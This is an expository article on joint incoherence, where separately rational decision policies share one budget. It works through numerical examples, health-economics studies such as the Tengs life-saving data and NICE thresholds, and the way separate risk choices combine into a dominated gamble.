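# Joint incoherence of separately rational policies that share one budget

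## What it means for policies to share a budget and be jointly incoherent

A person, a company or a computer program may follow different rules for different kinds of decisions, while all the rules draw on the same stock of money, time or machinery. The rules are jointly incoherent if their combined decisions lead to a result that is worse, by the decision-maker's own standards, than another it could have had. This can happen even when each rule is consistent on its own. The topic belongs to decision theory, the study of how to choose well, and has roots in probability theory and economics.

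In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, defines an agent's policy as a rule, possibly random, for choosing the next action based on everything the agent has seen and done so far. A domain policy makes all choices of one kind, such as those about security work, without taking account of choices in other domains. A decomposed agent is one agent whose choices come from several domain policies. Its shared budget is the limited stock of one or more resources that all of those policies draw on.

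### Utility, dominance and the money pump

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When the outcome is uncertain, the expected utility is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. For example, if a security scan has an even chance of finding a flaw, and finding one is worth 10 units while finding none is worth 0, the scan's expected utility is 5. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore prefers the scan to a sure benefit of 4 units.

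John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem, which Levine restates, that an agent chooses as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function if its preferences between gambles meet four conditions. The agent need not calculate that expectation. The first condition is that it can compare any two gambles, and the second is that its preferences never run in a circle. The third is that small changes in probability do not cause abrupt reversals in its preferences. The fourth is that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two it prefers.

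A policy's scores have no fixed scale, because multiplying them all by a positive constant doesn't change any of its choices. So if two policies each score 40 on their own scales, we can't tell which is doing better. Rescaling also doesn't change a policy's exchange rate, which is the amount of one resource it will give up for one unit of another.

One option dominates another when it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Checking for dominance doesn't require deciding how much each respect matters. Even someone who distrusts the idea of utility can agree that eight apples and an orange are better than five apples and an orange, provided apples are worth having.

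A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that leaves the agent with less than it had and nothing in return. The standard example is in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay for the reference site Arbital. Someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Starting with a slice of mushroom, they pay a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swap for onion and then for mushroom, both for free. They end up with the same kind of slice and one penny less, so keeping the first slice would have dominated the whole sequence.

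### One agent with two exchange rates

Suppose a software company hands its daily decisions to an agent with two domain policies. The security policy decides which flaws to patch and which code to audit. The features policy decides which new functions to build. Both draw on the same budget of 100 computing hours and 10 engineer-hours.

In security work, one engineer-hour replaces four hours of automated scanning, so the security policy will give up to 4 computing hours for one more engineer-hour. In feature work, an engineer-hour replaces only two hours of automated coding and testing, so the features policy will give up to 2. If a policy holds *c* computing hours and *e* engineer-hours, the security policy acts to maximise *c* + 4*e* and the features policy acts to maximise *c* + 2*e*. The constant rates keep the arithmetic simple, though in practice the tenth engineer-hour usually helps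 less than the first.

Each policy is locally coherent, meaning that within its own domain it never makes a set of choices that some available alternative dominates. The security policy accepts only trades that raise its score, *c* + 4*e*. No series of these trades can form a money pump, because a money pump would end with fewer hours of one kind and no more of the other, and therefore a lower score. The policy also never picks a dominated bundle from a menu, because a bundle with more of one resource and no less of the other always scores higher. The same proof works for the features policy with 2 in place of 4.

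Suppose each policy holds half of the budget, 50 computing hours and 5 engineer-hours, and someone offers to trade at three computing hours per engineer-hour, in either direction. The security policy buys an engineer-hour because that raises its score from 70 to 71, and the features policy sells one because that raises its score from 60 to 61. The agent therefore buys and sells an engineer-hour at the same price on the same day.

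An engineer-hour is worth both 4 and 2 to the company's agent, even though neither value comes from a mistake.

Another example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* shows why to expect a single answer. A hospital administrator named Robert has $100 million and many ways to save lives with it. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one child, a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three people, and hygiene training for nurses costs $10,000 and saves an expected hundred. If Robert's choices save as many lives as the money can, an observer can find some price per life, perhaps $500,000, such that Robert takes the options that cost less per life and refuses those that cost more. (Options too large for the remaining budget complicate this slightly.) The observer can infer this number even though Robert may never think of it and may even find it offensive.

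But Robert works from one list, while the software company's agent has two, and neither policy compares entries on its own list with entries on the other. Whether the gap between 4 and 2 does any harm depends on how the hours are divided between the policies. It wastes hours if the security policy still has computing hours to give up while the features policy still has engineer-hours, and an outsider who can trade with both policies may be able to keep the difference.

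### Inconsistency, conflict and joint incoherence

Joint incoherence is different from inconsistency inside one policy, which *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* also illustrates. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. She gave four apples for each orange and then traded two oranges away for two and three apples, so no single exchange rate explains her trades. The inconsistency is in Alice's own rule, and anyone who reads through her trades will find it.

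A security policy would have Alice's problem if it gave up 4 computing hours for an engineer-hour on Monday and gave up an engineer-hour for 2 computing hours on Tuesday, with no change in the work. An auditor could find this fault from that policy's records alone. At the software company, where the rates are the same, an auditor could check each policy's records separately for a year and find nothing wrong.

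A coherent agent can still have conflicting goals and face hard choices between them. An hour an engineer spends patching is an hour not spent on new features, so a company that wants both must accept less of one to get more of the other. Robert faces the same kind of choice if he cares more about saving children than about saving the old. He might count one ten-year-old as equal to five seventy-year-olds and shift money accordingly. A single utility function can contain both goals, with a weight on each, and an agent that maximises it trades one for the other at a consistent rate.

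Policies can be jointly incoherent without having opposed aims. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes AI systems that split a question among several components. In its example, a research component puts the probability of a Republican victory at 0.6, while a forecasting component puts the probability of a Democratic victory at 0.6. Each number is a valid probability, but together they add up to 1.2 for two outcomes of which only one can happen. If the system buys a ticket on each outcome at those prices, and a winning ticket pays $1, it spends $1.20 to get back at most $1.

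Coherence therefore has to be judged both for each policy and for the set. A set of policies is jointly coherent if no combination of trades that they accept adds up to a sure loss. In the strict sense, a decomposed agent is jointly incoherent when each of its policies is coherent on its own but the set fails this test. Joint incoherence can also appear without any trading, as a dominated allocation, which is a division of resources for which another feasible division is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Economists call such a division Pareto-inefficient. Nau, in *Imprecise Probabilities in Noncooperative Games*, connects the two symptoms by treating an inefficient allocation as an opportunity for riskless profit, so long as people know about it and trading costs little.

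The phrase "adds up" relies on the additivity of trades, the assumption that an agent that accepts each of two trades also accepts both together. This is doubtful for a single careful person, since the first purchase may change how much the second is worth. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, regard the assumption as reasonable only when the transactions are small. They also point out that in a market nobody has to accept both trades. If two traders will each buy a ticket on a different one of two mutually exclusive events, a third party can sell to each of them and has in effect sold both tickets to the pair. Domain policies that ignore each other resemble those two traders, except that the policies pay from the same account.

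### Where the idea comes from

The test of sure loss was first applied to beliefs. The philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked in passing that a bookmaker could win for certain against anyone whose degrees of belief broke the rules of probability, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the point into a theory in 1937. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, de Finetti identified a degree of belief with the odds at which a person would bet, and called a set of beliefs coherent if no combination of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. Beliefs pass this test exactly when they obey the laws of probability. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) still uses the theorem, taking the largest guaranteed win against an AI model's stated probabilities as a measure of their incoherence. The term "joint coherence" comes from Nau and McCardle's *Coherent Behavior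 in Noncooperative Games* (1990), which extended the test from one person to the players of a game, who each have their own money. Players who are individually coherent can still, as a group, offer an observer a certain profit, and they are jointly coherent if they do not.

Economists found a similar structure in ordinary choices. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave people two decisions at once and found that most chose a combination plainly worse than another on offer. This is narrow framing, which means judging each decision alone even though its outcome adds to that of others. Economists also call it narrow bracketing, and its opposite broad bracketing, after Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999), in *Choice Bracketing*. Rabin and Weizsäcker make the link to de Finetti explicit in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*. A person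 who brackets narrowly never takes a dominated option within any one decision, but another available combination may dominate the combined choices. Richard Thaler's idea of mental budgeting is the closest to a set of domain policies. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, describe it as bracketing broadly within a category of goods and narrowly across categories.

The same ideas later entered a debate about machines. A coherence argument holds that an agent which does not act as if it maximised one utility function will in some situations choose a dominated option. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* predicts from this that whatever process makes an AI very capable will also have removed the self-defeating behaviour that humans could notice, so the AI will probably look to us as if it had a consistent utility function. Levine similarly argues that competition may weed out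 agents with exploitable preferences, but considers the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback. Other writers reject the premise. The bibliography of *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists the essays *There are no coherence theorems* and *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. The essays *Why Subagents?* (2019) and *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) extended the dispute to agents made of several parts.

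## When dividing a budget among policies wastes resources

Suppose the software company's agent had only one resource to divide, the 100 computing hours, and that an extra hour always did some good in either domain. If the security policy gets 70 hours and the features policy gets 30, moving ten hours to features would produce more new functions but leave more flaws unpatched. Moving ten hours to security would do the opposite. No other split therefore dominates 70/30, and the same is true of 50/50 and even 99/1. The company's owners may find 99/1 absurd, but that judgment depends on how much security matters relative to features, which a check for dominance does not determine. The only dominated divisions are those that leave hours idle or give a policy more hours than it can use.

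Separate policies that share a budget therefore waste resources only if some change would help one goal without hurting another. Such a change can exist if both policies serve the same goal, if they share a second resource they could swap for the first, or if the agent divides its budget more than once.

### When both policies serve one goal

The argument about Robert's hospital in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* starts by requiring, without reference to prices, that no reallocation of the same money could save more lives. Suppose the hospital divides its $100 million between two domain policies, one for surgery and one for infection control. The surgery budget covers the liver transplant, but the infection control budget has run out, so the hospital turns down the hygiene course. Cancelling the transplant and paying for the course would lose one life, save a hundred and leave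 $990,000 over.

The hospital can make a move of this kind whenever it accepts an option that costs more per life than one it refuses, provided it can buy the options in small amounts. If there is no such pair, every accepted option costs no more per life than any refused one, and any number between the two groups can serve as the hospital's price for a life. If Robert accepts everything below $500,000 a life and refuses everything above $600,000, with nothing on offer in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well. Robert need not value money to have such a price, because it measures the lives that a dollar could have saved elsewhere. That is the same for every dollar, since any dollar can pay for any option.

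Large options complicate this, because an option with a low cost per life can still exceed the budget. In one of the essay's examples, an option would save 100,000 lives for $200 million, which is only $2,000 a life but twice Robert's whole budget. In another, Robert has $4 million left, and the options are saving 15 lives for $5 million or 8 lives for $4 million. He can afford only the second, even though it costs $500,000 a life and the first costs about $333,000.

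When options are large, these problems can be more serious than the minor blemishes the essay takes them for. Suppose Robert has $10 million left and three options, each of which he must buy whole or not at all. One costs $6 million and saves 12 people, and the other two cost $5 million each and save 9 people each. The first is the best value at $500,000 a life, but after buying it Robert can't afford either of the others. He saves the most lives by buying the other two, which save 18 people at about $556,000 a life, and no single price per life explains that choice. The hospital argument is exact only when the agent can buy every option in small amounts, though it is a good approximation when each option is small compared with the budget.

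Computing hours do come in small amounts, so we can work out how best to divide them. Suppose the software company cares about patches and features only for the revenue they bring in. With *x* hours the security policy brings in 6√*x* thousand dollars, and with *y* hours the features policy brings in 8√*y* thousand. Because of the square roots, returns diminish, and four times the hours bring in only twice the revenue. The marginal return, which is the revenue added by one more hour, is about 3/√*x* thousand dollars for security and 4/√*y* thousand for features.

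If the marginal return is higher in features, moving a little time from security to features raises revenue, and if it is higher in security, moving time the other way does. At the best division neither move helps, so

3/√*x* = 4/√*y*, with *x* + *y* = 100.

The solution is *x* = 36 and *y* = 64, which brings in 36 + 64 = 100 thousand dollars. It satisfies the equal-marginal-return condition, which requires every policy that receives some of a resource to get the same benefit from its last unit. (A policy that receives none may have a lower marginal return.) Here the last hour adds 0.5 thousand dollars in either domain. That amount is also the shadow price of computing time, the value of one more hour in its best remaining use.

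| Hours for security / features | Revenue (thousands) | Marginal return in security | Marginal return in features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 / 64 | 100.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 / 50 | 99.0 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| 10 / 90 | 94.9 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 90 / 10 | 82.2 | 0.32 | 1.26 |

An equal split puts 14 hours in the wrong domain but loses only 1% of the revenue. Near the best division, the last hours are almost equally productive in both domains, so moving a few of them changes revenue little. The loss grows roughly with the square of the number of misplaced hours: misplacing 7 loses about $260, and misplacing 14 loses about four times as much. A 90/10 split, where the marginal returns differ by a factor of four, loses nearly 18%. An agent whose policies value an hour similarly, at 0.42 and 0.57, would therefore gain little from coordinating them, and coordination might cost more than it saved.

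This depends on returns diminishing smoothly. If an hour spent on security brought in $1,000 and an hour spent on features brought in $2,000, however many hours each policy already had, then every hour given to security instead of features, including the first, would cost the company $1,000.

### When there are two resources to swap

With two resources, we can find waste without measuring security and features in the same dollars, as we had to in the last example. At the original equal division, the company would have given up 3 computing hours for an engineer-hour under the security policy, and an engineer-hour for 3 computing hours under the features policy.

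If the two policies trade with each other instead of with an outsider, each swap raises both scores by 1, without the company using extra hours or anyone having to decide whether security matters more than features. Five swaps take the scores from 70 and 60 to 75 and 65. The equal division was therefore a dominated allocation, even though it was the obvious fair choice and each policy used its half without a mistake.

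Any swap rate between the two policies' own exchange rates of 2 and 4 would have raised both scores, and the choice of rate only determines which score gains more. At 2.5, each swap adds 1.5 to the security score and 0.5 to the features score.

The swaps stop helping after the fifth because the features policy has no engineer-hours left. In more realistic cases they stop helping sooner. As the security policy gains engineer-hours, each additional hour is less useful to it, and as the features policy loses them, its remaining hours become more valuable. The two policies' exchange rates move closer together, and once they are equal, perhaps at 3, no swap can help both. So when returns diminish smoothly, an allocation of two resources is undominated only if all the policies that hold some of both have the same exchange rate between the two resources.

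### When the agent repeats a fixed split

A single resource can also go to waste if the agent divides it several times. Suppose an agent has 10 hours a month and two goals, A and B. In the first month, an hour yields 4 units of A or 1 unit of B. In the second month, the yields are reversed. If the agent gives each goal 5 hours every month, each goal gets 20 units in one month and 5 in the other, for a total of 25. If it spends the whole first month on A and the whole second month on B, each goal gets 40.

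Neither month's equal split looks wrong on its own, because giving A an extra hour in a month takes an hour from B. The waste appears only when we compare the months. Moving one hour from B to A in the first month and one hour from A to B in the second adds 4 − 1 = 3 units to each goal. The agent could have made this swap without moving any hours between months, because first-month hours and second-month hours act like two different resources that it can trade between the goals.

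A rule that fixes each domain's share in advance has this problem whenever returns vary. The agent should instead fix the relative importance of its goals and allocate hours according to the returns. If it values a unit of A and a unit of B equally, it will spend the first month on A and the second on B. It will do the same for any weights less lopsided than 4 to 1. Changing the weights from month to month can be worse than a fixed split. An agent that cares almost only about B in the first month and almost only about A in the second would finish with 10 units of each.

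### One set of weights for every decision

In each of these cases the agent gives up one goal for another at different rates in different places. A general result describes what it has to do instead. Let a plan *z* cover every decision the agent makes, in all domains and at all times, and let *G*₁(*z*), …, *G*ₙ(*z*) be the scores of its *n* goals under that plan. Suppose the resources are divisible and the returns are concave, which means that a plan halfway between two others scores at least the average of their scores on every goal. Diminishing returns such as 6√*x* are concave, and so are constant returns such as *c* + 4*e*. Then for every undominated plan there are weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ, none of them negative and not all zero, such that the plan maximises

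*w*₁*G*₁(*z*) + … + *w*ₙ*G*ₙ(*z*).

We can see why with two goals by drawing each plan as a point, with its score for one goal on each axis. An undominated plan lies on the outer edge of the region that the agent can reach. Because returns are concave, this edge has no dents, so through any point on it we can draw a straight line with no reachable point beyond it. The slope of that line gives the relative weights of the two goals.

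Conversely, a plan that maximises a weighted sum with only positive weights can't be dominated. A plan that dominated it would score at least as well on every goal and better on at least one, so its weighted sum would be higher, which is impossible. This can fail if a weight is zero. For example, if features have zero weight, a plan can waste the hours that security can't use and still have the highest possible sum.

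We can use the result to test the software company's original allocation. Give security a weight of 1 and features a weight of *w*. A computing hour adds 1 to the weighted sum in security and *w* in features, so dividing the computing hours makes sense only if *w* is exactly 1. An engineer-hour adds 4 in security and 2*w* in features, so dividing the engineer-hours makes sense only if *w* is exactly 2. The company divided both, which doesn't make sense for any single *w*. If *w* is between 1 and 2, the best plan puts all the engineer-hours into security and all the computing hours into features, for scores of 40 in security and 100 in features.

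The result doesn't determine which weights to use. A company that values security a hundred times as much as features can have an undominated plan, and so can a company with the opposite view. Using different weights in different places wastes resources. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* hints at a case in which Robert shifts money to save 2 children instead of 8 old people, and elsewhere shifts money to save 2 old people instead of 1 child. If he makes the first shift once and the second twice, the hospital saves as many children as before but 4 fewer old people.

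An agent can meet the condition and still have separate policies. Once the weights are fixed, each resource has one shadow price, measured in units of the weighted sum. The agent can then use the weights and prices to apply each policy in its own domain without considering the others, though finding the prices in practice is a separate problem. Risk makes this harder because the agent also has to judge the combined gamble.

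### What fails when returns are not concave

Some projects are worthwhile only when they are large. Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between two goals, and each goal's score is the square of the hours it receives. An equal split gives each goal 25. No other division dominates this one, because moving hours helps one goal and hurts the other, but the equal split doesn't maximize the weighted sum of the scores under any weights. With equal weights, the sum is 50, while giving all 10 hours to one goal makes it 100. With unequal weights, giving all the hours to the more heavily weighted goal still produces a higher sum than the equal split. Marginal returns are the same for both goals at the equal split, so an agent that checked only whether they were equal would settle on the division with the lowest unweighted total.

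When the decision repeats over two months, splitting the budget equally each month is a dominated plan, although neither split is dominated within its own month. The equal splits give each goal a total of 50, while spending one month's whole budget on each goal gives each 100.

Health economists have studied these difficulties closely because a health service has to choose among treatments of very different sizes. They usually measure benefits in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), each equivalent to one year in full health. The standard rule is to adopt a treatment if it costs less per QALY than a threshold price. McKenna, Chalabi and colleagues (2008), in *Budgetary Policies and Available Actions*, report that earlier work had shown this rule can be optimal only if there is a single budget and treatments are divisible or small compared with it.

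*Rationing in an era of multiple tight constraints* (Dakin and Tsiachristas, 2024) gives a worked example of what can happen otherwise, using six real groups of joint-replacement patients and 17 invented treatments. Its imaginary health service has £1.4 billion and 128,000 hours of operating-theatre time. If the service adopts every treatment that costs less than £20,000 per QALY, it overspends by £35.7 million and needs 30,000 more theatre hours than it has. Lowering the threshold to £15,000 fixes the overspending, but the service still runs out of theatre time because a threshold based only on money doesn't account for a second scarce resource.

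Dakin and Tsiachristas then tried pricing theatre time by counting each pound spent on it as £5.36. If the service must adopt each treatment fully or not at all, this rule leaves £87 million and more than 23,000 theatre hours unused. Comparing whole combinations of treatments produced the best plan, which left out three treatments that cost less than £20,000 per QALY and included two that cost more, much as Robert did with the last $10 million.

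### The life-saving programme studies

The best-known attempt to measure this kind of waste is *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995). A team led by Tammy Tengs collected published estimates for 587 American life-saving measures, from vaccinations to limits on factory emissions. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved. The median cost per life-year was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for measures against injuries, and $2.8 million for control of toxic substances.

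In a 1996 follow-up study, Tengs and John Graham estimated the gain from reallocating the money, using national figures for 185 of the measures. Tengs summarised the results in a 1997 report for NCPA, an American think tank. The 185 measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective of them would have saved about 1.23 million years of life and some 60,000 more lives a year. A measure's cost-effectiveness had no relation to whether the country had adopted it.

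At the extremes, the waste is much larger than the small losses near a best division. Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per life-year, while controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per life-year. Tengs calculated that moving $45,000 a year from the plants to the screening would add 192 years of life. At $5.4 million per life-year, the plants' workers would lose about three days of life in total.

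The figures also show why the average cost of a life-year is a poor guide to how much to pay for one. In 1997 the average was about $37,000. But the best use of $21.4 billion would have included every measure that cost up to about $600,000 per life-year, because the cheapest measures can use only a limited amount of money. Rejecting every measure that cost more than the average would have left much of the budget unspent.

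Tengs also tested some rules of thumb on a smaller set of ten measures, which cost $210 million and saved 7,645 life-years. Paying first for the measures with the largest total benefit would have saved 8,357 life-years, starting with the cheapest would have saved 8,367, and starting with those that reached the most people would have saved 8,999. Ranking by cost per life-year would have saved 9,325, 22% more than the actual spending did. The choice of measures made a much smaller difference in this set than across all 185.

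Much of the spread was between government agencies, each of which, like a domain policy, deals with one kind of hazard. The median regulation proposed by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cost about a hundred times as much per life-year saved as the median highway-safety standard. Among 139 proposed regulations, those in force cost $4.11 billion a year and saved 94,000 life-years. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective of the 139 would have saved 211,000.

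The law professor Lisa Heinzerling disputed the data behind these numbers in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002). She found that the EPA had never put into force 79 of the 90 environmental measures in the 1996 study. Tengs had testified that the study assumed no implementation for only 20 of its 185 measures. So the study must have counted at least 59 measures as partly in place when no agency had required them. Its calculation therefore moved money out of programmes that, in Heinzerling's view, nobody was spending money on.

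Some measures also appeared more than once, with very different cost estimates. Arsenic controls at glass plants were listed at both $2.3 million and $51 million per life-year. The controls at phosphorus plants, the report's example of poor value, were listed five times. If the calculation treated two estimates for one measure as separate measures, it could show savings that came only from using the lower estimate.

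Heinzerling also objects to the choice of a single measure of benefit. Life-years leave out nonfatal illnesses and damage to ecosystems, which are among the main reasons for controlling pollution. The studies also discounted future life-years by 5% for each year of delay, so a year of life 42 years away counted for about an eighth of one today. This makes cancer prevention look expensive, because cancer usually appears long after exposure. If an agency has several goals, a policy's high cost per life-year may reflect the weight the agency gives to goals other than saving life-years.

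In *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* (2002), Tengs replied that the experts the team consulted had judged that some firms adopted controls voluntarily, and that medical and safety measures also have uncounted benefits. In *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002), Heinzerling partly accepted the point about benefits but complained that Tengs still hadn't said which controls firms had supposedly adopted, or why they would spend millions of dollars per life saved without having to.

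The estimate of 60,000 lives is therefore unreliable, at least as far as it depends on money taken from environmental rules. The wide spread of costs is better supported, since it also appears within medicine, where heart transplants cost $158,000 per life-year and sickle cell screening $236. The $21.4 billion was also never one budget. It included spending by private firms and households as well as by government, and no official could have moved a factory's spending on filters to screening babies. The studies measure how far a country was from the best use of its resources, not how much a single agent with a shared budget wastes.

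### A health service with two prices

England's National Health Service (NHS) is closer to a decomposed agent, because it pays for different kinds of decisions out of one budget. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which new drugs the service should fund, and for many years it generally accepted drugs that cost up to £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. Other officials decide how to spend the rest. *Population-health impact of new drugs* (Naci, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) uses an estimate that this other spending produces a QALY for about £15,000. If so, moving £30,000 from a drug at the top of NICE's range to existing services would lose one QALY and gain two.

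Naci and colleagues added up the health effects of 183 drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. The drugs cost the NHS an extra £75.1 billion and gave about 19.8 million patients a total of 3.75 million QALYs. At £15,000 per QALY, the same money would have bought 5 million QALYs from existing services, so the net loss was 1.25 million. Drugs against infections typically cost £6,478 per QALY and brought a net gain, while cancer drugs typically cost £30,000 per QALY and brought a net loss of 870,000 QALYs. NICE accepted trastuzumab for stomach cancer at £43,206 per QALY, which meant giving up 2.88 QALYs elsewhere for each one gained.

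The size of the loss depends almost entirely on the shadow price. Dividing £75.1 billion by 3.75 million gives an average of about £20,000 per QALY for the new drugs. If existing services also needed £20,000 to produce a QALY, the loss would nearly vanish, and at £30,000 Naci and colleagues found a net gain. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England*, a paper on the uncertainty of such figures, lists published estimates from £18,317 down to a range of £5,000 to £10,000. They all come from a core group of researchers who revised their method over a decade. Every estimate is below £20,000, which supports the conclusion that the drugs displaced more health than they produced, but the estimates vary too much to establish how much more.

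The price also changes with the budget. In a small numerical model, McKenna and colleagues traced the health gained from each additional £1 million as a budget grew. The gain fell in steps, because the service pays for the best treatments first, and it reached zero at £35.8 million, when every patient already had the most effective treatment. As the budget grew, the threshold rose from about £4,700 per unit of health to about £14,000, so a threshold that is right for one budget will be wrong for another. Dakin and Tsiachristas point out that a very large new programme can also make a threshold wrong, because paying for it means cutting other treatments, including increasingly valuable ones.

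In December 2025 Britain agreed with the United States to raise its spending on new medicines from 0.3% of national income to at least 0.6% over ten years, in return for relief from threatened tariffs. NICE has since raised its threshold range to £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, following a government decision. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) object in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* that a threshold should estimate what the health service can achieve with its last pound, which they put at about one QALY per £13,000. They cite a forecast that each extra £1 billion a year for new medicines would cost nearly 120,000 QALYs, which implies about £8,300 per QALY, less than their own central figure. According to an analysis in *The British Medical Journal*, described in *UK-US pharma deal could lead to nearly 230,000 unnecessary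 deaths in England* (Cooban, 2026), the deal will cost the NHS £45 billion by the end of 2036 and could lead to 229,000 extra deaths if the government provides no new money.

The higher threshold widens the gap between the two prices and so increases the waste, if health is the only measure. But the government also wants exports and investment in the drug industry, and it could be deliberately giving those goals enough weight to accept a loss of health. The choice would be dominated only if some other use of the money did at least as well on all of the government's goals and better on one. The journal's analysts doubt that the deal achieves much, because they expect its annual cost by 2031 to exceed the value of all Britain's drug exports to the United States.

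## How separate choices about risk combine into a worse gamble

The NHS pays a different price for a year of healthy life when it buys new drugs than when it funds existing services. An agent that uses a separate policy to choose gambles in each domain can likewise trade risk against expected return at different rates. Its combined gamble may then be worse than another it could have had, whatever its attitude to risk.

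A gamble's expected value is its average payoff, weighted by probability. A policy's certainty equivalent for a gamble is the sure amount that it values as much as the gamble. This amount is below the expected value for cautious policies and above it for risk-seeking ones, so they often disagree about which of two gambles is better. But all policies that prefer more money to less will prefer a gamble that has first-order stochastic dominance over the other, which means that its chance of exceeding any given amount is at least as high, and is higher for some amount.

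### A pair of choices that loses ten cents

Tversky and Kahneman's pair of decisions is the standard example. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, restate it in small dollar amounts. One decision is between

- A: a sure gain of $2.40
- B: a 25% chance of gaining $10, and otherwise nothing

The other is between

- C: a sure loss of $7.50
- D: a 75% chance of losing $10, and otherwise nothing

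Suppose an agent has a cautious policy for gains and a risk-seeking policy for losses. The cautious policy gives a gain of *x* dollars a utility of √*x*. Option A is then worth 1.55 and option B is worth 0.25 × √10 = 0.79, so the agent takes A. The risk-seeking policy gives a loss of *x* dollars a utility of −√*x*. Option C is then worth −2.74 and option D 0.75 × (−√10) = −2.37, so the agent takes D. Both policies maximise expected utility, and neither chosen option is dominated within its own decision.

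The agent receives the sum of the two results:

| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A with D (chosen) | gain $2.40 | lose $7.60 |
| B with C (rejected) | gain $2.50 | lose $7.50 |

B with C is the same gamble as A with D, plus ten cents. D is B with $10 subtracted from both payoffs, so the two carry exactly the same risk. The cautious policy chose A over B, giving up ten cents of B's $2.50 expected value to avoid that risk. The risk-seeking policy then chose D over C, which brought the risk back with no gain in expected value, since C and D both lose $7.50 on average.

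B with C can still turn out worse than A with D. If separate draws settle B and D, the agent could be lucky with D when it would have been unlucky with B, and then A with D would have paid more. The ten cents is a difference between the two sets of chances, and it would hold in every outcome if a single draw settled both gambles, so that B paid $10 exactly when D cost nothing.

Rabin and Weizsäcker know of no theory of choice based on the total outcome that allows someone to prefer A with D, although more than a quarter of the participants they paid according to their choices picked it. The ten-cent loss is specific to these offers. Under the cautious policy, the agent would take any sure gain above $0.625 over B, and under the risk-seeking policy, it would take D over any sure loss above $5.625. With a sure gain of $0.63 and a sure loss of $5.63, the agent would still choose A and D, and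 would be $3.74 worse off than with the opposite choices.

### Two cautious policies

The policies don't need opposite attitudes. Suppose the software company's security and features policies are both cautious and both have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). A policy of this kind gives a payoff of *x* dollars a utility of 1 − exp(−*rx*), where exp(*y*) means the number *e* raised to the power *y*. The coefficient *r* measures caution, and a higher *r* means that the policy gives up more expected value to avoid a risk. The certainty equivalent of a gamble *X* is

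−(1/*r*) ln E[exp(−*rX*)],

where E stands for the expected value and ln for the natural logarithm.

Each policy faces its own coin flip for $100 or nothing, with *r* = 0.02 for security and *r* = 0.005 for features. For security, the expected value inside the logarithm is (1 + exp(−2))/2 = 0.568, which makes the flip worth $28.31. For features, it is (1 + exp(−0.5))/2 = 0.803, which makes the flip worth $43.81.

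Now suppose the security policy can swap its flip for a sure $30, and the features policy can swap its flip for a sure $43. Security takes the $30 and features keeps the flip, so the company gets $30 or $130 with equal chances. If security had kept its flip and features had taken the sure amount, the company would have had $43 or $143 with equal chances, which is the same gamble plus $13.

Either way, the company keeps one flip and gives up the other. A flip is worth $50 on average, so the company paid $20 to get rid of one through security when it could have paid $7 through features. This is the same problem as the two exchange rates, with risk in place of engineer-hours. The company can lose at most just under $15.50 on one pair of flips like these, the difference between the two certainty equivalents.

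### Which attitudes are safe when one rule makes every choice

Giving both policies the same attitude to risk doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose both use the utility function √*x*. The security policy chooses between a sure $26 and a coin flip for $100 or nothing. It values the flip at $25, so it takes the $26. The features policy chooses between a sure $145 and a flip for $100 or $200. It values the flip at $145.71, so it takes the flip. The company ends up with $126 or $226. The opposite choices would have given it $145 or $245, which is $19 more however the coin landed.

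Both flips have payoffs $100 apart, but that spread matters less under a square-root policy when the payoffs are higher. The risk premium, which is a gamble's expected value minus its certainty equivalent, is $25 for the flip between nothing and $100 but only $4.29 for the flip between $100 and $200.

Rabin and Weizsäcker turned this observation into a theorem about an agent that applies one set of preferences to each decision separately. Take any gamble *L* and add the same amount *s* to all its payoffs. If the risk premium changes by more than some amount *d*, there are two independent decisions, each with two options, in which the agent's combined choice is worse than another by at least *d*. The proof has four steps:

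1. Suppose the premium is larger for *L* than for the shifted gamble. (If it is smaller, exchange their roles.)
2. Offer the agent *L* or a sure amount slightly above its certainty equivalent for *L*. It takes the sure amount.
3. Offer it the shifted gamble or a sure amount slightly below its certainty equivalent for that gamble. It takes the gamble.
4. Reverse both choices. The agent bears the same risk as before, but its payoffs are higher by almost the whole difference between the two premiums.

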